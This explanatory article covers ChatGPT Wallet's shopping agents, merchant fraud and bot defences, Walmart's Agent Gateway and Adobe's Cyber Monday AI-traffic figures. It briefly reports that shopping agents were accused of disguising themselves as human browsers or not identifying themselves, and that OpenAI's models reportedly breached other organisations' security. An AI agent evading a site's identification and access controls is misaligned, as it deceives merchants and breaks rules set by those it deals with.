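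*OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that OpenAI is taking no cut of purchases for now. The 4% that Shopify merchants used to owe would come to $2.20 on the drill and screws. A commission would also be harder to collect than it was under Instant Checkout, which merchants had to sign up for, because a dot can buy from a shop that has no agreement with OpenAI. To earn money from such a sale, OpenAI would have to charge shoppers, take a share of what the card networks earn, or persuade shops to pay voluntarily.

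The wallet also started with far fewer potential users. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026 and nearly 100 million paying users at the end of the third quarter, so about 8% of users paid for any plan, and Pro subscribers were only some of those. In early December, after Thanksgiving, Black Friday and Cyber Monday, OpenAI and American Express began extending the wallet to US Plus subscribers who had an Amex card and access to dots (Apetrei, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*).

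### Getting past the shop's defences

Shops don't have to build a new checkout, but many will have to stop their security systems from rejecting AI agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, points out that merchants will have to do most of the adjusting. Retailers have spent years blocking software that buys things automatically, and now have to distinguish the programs they want from the ones they don't.

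A dot can fail at two points. A website's firewall may block it from loading the page. If it gets through, the shop's fraud system may decline the payment or cancel the order afterwards. The order can look suspicious because a program is filling in the form and the card number is new to the shop.

OpenAI published a Commerce Partner Playbook to help with both problems. In it, OpenAI asks websites to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for agents to sign their requests cryptographically so that the site can check who sent them. It also asks merchants to work with their payment and fraud-prevention companies on recognising agents' purchases. OpenAI is working on this with the fraud-prevention companies Forter, Riskified, Sardine and Signifyd, and with payment companies including Stripe and Adyen.

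Signatures would settle the part of Amazon's complaint about Meta's Muse that concerned the agent not identifying itself. They won't help where a company has decided to keep agents out. On 11 November, two days before the wallet's launch, United Airlines said it would block agents from booking tickets. Its policy also covers agents that reach it through travel agencies and price-comparison sites, according to Steele. Constantin says the financial companies Schwab and JPMorgan are also blocking AI agents.

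Steele sees customers' distrust as another obstacle, because they have heard a lot about AI making things up and OpenAI has admitted that its own models breached other organisations' security. The wallet partly addresses this worry by giving a dot a token instead of the real card number, and only with the shopper's approval. But the dot still needs a delivery address, and it may learn a good deal about the shopper in other ways.

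The wallet avoids several problems that made Instant Checkout hard to expand. OpenAI had to set up each retailer individually for that system, while a dot can use a shop's existing website. The dot can see current stock on the product page, so it is less likely to offer something that sold out since the shop's last daily file. The shop also calculates and collects sales tax as it does for its other online orders, which probably makes it harder for a state to treat ChatGPT as the marketplace. But OpenAI depends on its agent navigating thousands of differently designed websites, a problem that the Agentic Commerce Protocol's structured messages were meant to avoid.

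### Using the wallet at Walmart

In principle, a dot can use the wallet at any shop that accepts its card and allows the agent access. At Walmart, much depends on how the dot reaches the shop.

A dot connected through Walmart's Agent Gateway would have little use for the wallet, because Walmart already handles payment there, as it does when a customer shops with Sparky inside ChatGPT.

A dot could instead open Walmart's website, fill a cart and enter the token on the payment page. The page should accept the token, which has the same parts as an ordinary card, but Walmart's fraud checks might block the purchase. Walmart's rules also forbid outside agents from changing the payment method. Replacing a customer's saved card with a token could well break that rule, although it is less clear how the rule would apply to a customer with no saved card.

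Walmart also has good reasons to steer dots towards the Gateway, where it has more control over their orders. The wallet would therefore do little for most Walmart customers except let them avoid storing a card with Walmart. It is probably more useful at smaller shops that have no connection to ChatGPT and lack the staff to build one.

### Visits from AI tools on Cyber Monday

Americans spent $48.6 billion online in the five days from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday, 9.9% more than in 2025, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). They spent $15.6 billion on Cyber Monday, half a billion more than Adobe had forecast. The Agile Brand Guide's *Black Friday Weekend 2026* (2026) reported that fewer people went to physical stores that weekend.

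Adobe counts a visit as AI traffic when someone reaches a shop's website by clicking a link in an AI chat service or browser. This leaves out shoppers who choose a television in ChatGPT and then type in the shop's address, as well as those who ask Sparky for help in Walmart's app, since they are already in the shop. It includes people who had decided what to buy before they opened the chatbot. The figure therefore measures referrals, and a person still makes any purchase.

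AI traffic on Cyber Monday 2026 rose 91% from the year before and 1,373% over two years. These figures imply growth of about 670% in the first of those years, so the growth rate has dropped sharply. However, each year added roughly 700 visits for every 100 on Cyber Monday 2024, bringing the total to about 770 in 2025 and 1,470 in 2026. Growth for November was a little faster, with visits more than doubling in the run-up to Black Friday, according to GeekRadar's *Visits from AI tools to US shops more than doubled* (2026).

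The table compares visitors from AI tools with all other visitors, using Adobe's figures, including those Sugue reported for September. Order size is calculated from the two rows above it, by dividing revenue per visit by the conversion rate.

| AI visitors compared with others | Cyber Monday 2025 | September 2026 | Cyber Monday 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion rate (share of visits ending in a purchase) | 17% higher | 90% higher | 72% higher |
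| Revenue per visit | 35% higher | 83% higher | 103% higher |
| Average order | 15% larger | 4% smaller | 18% larger |
| Time on the website | 36% more | 73% more | 94% more |
| Pages per visit | 2% more | 25% more | 47% more |

AI visitors' advantage in conversion was smaller on Cyber Monday than in September, probably because discounts make almost everyone readier to buy that day. AI visitors' orders were larger, though. People may use chatbots more often to shop for expensive products such as laptops than for small purchases such as socks, and many buy laptops on Cyber Monday. Adobe also found that shoppers in general moved towards the most expensive products in several categories, including electronics and tools.

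Visitors from AI tools were 67% more likely than other visitors to put something in a cart and 72% more likely to buy. If every purchase went through a cart, AI visitors who used one were only about 3% more likely to complete a purchase than other visitors who did. The same calculation gives 24% for September. Both times, most of the difference appeared before checkout, which fits the idea that chatbots mainly help people choose, or attract people who are already close to choosing.

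Adobe's comparison still doesn't adjust for the shop or the product, so it can't establish the company's claim that AI use was "driving more revenue" for retailers.

AI's share of sales was probably still small. Sensor Tower put AI tools' share of visits at 0.6% during the 2025 holidays. If AI visits then grew by 91% while total visits stayed level, the share would now be about 1.1%. With twice the revenue per visit, AI visitors would account for about 2.3% of Cyber Monday's online spending, or around $360 million. This rough estimate combines two companies' data, and growth in total visits would lower it. By comparison, Adobe credited paid search with 31.5% of revenue, affiliates and partners with 25.1%, and social media with 4.5%.

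### Orders placed by agents

Surveys give much larger numbers because they count any use of AI while shopping, even if the shopper then pays in a store. Before the season, 69% of US consumers planned to use AI, according to an Impact survey in EMARKETER's *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (2026). The most popular uses were finding deals, comparing prices and summarising promotions. People also wanted product recommendations, review summaries and checks on what local stores had in stock.

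On Black Friday, more than half of shoppers used AI to choose what to buy, but AI agents placed only about one in 6,150 orders (0.016%) (Manic, 2026, *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*). If that ratio held for all US online shopping and agents' orders were of average size, agents spent about $2 million of the day's $13.1 billion.

Under the assumptions used for Cyber Monday, about one order in 50 came from a visit through an AI link, more than a hundred times as many as agents placed on Black Friday. The two figures come from different dates and sources, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

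Any count of orders placed by agents may be too low, because an agent working in the user's own browser can look like a person. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising its agent this way. The true number would still have to be about 60 times the count for agents to have placed 1% of orders.

The low number is weaker evidence about what shoppers want. On Black Friday, the wallet was two weeks old and open only to US Pro subscribers, Walmart had introduced its Gateway by invitation, and Amazon was blocking Muse. Most people who might have wanted an agent to do their holiday shopping had few ways to try one at the largest shops.
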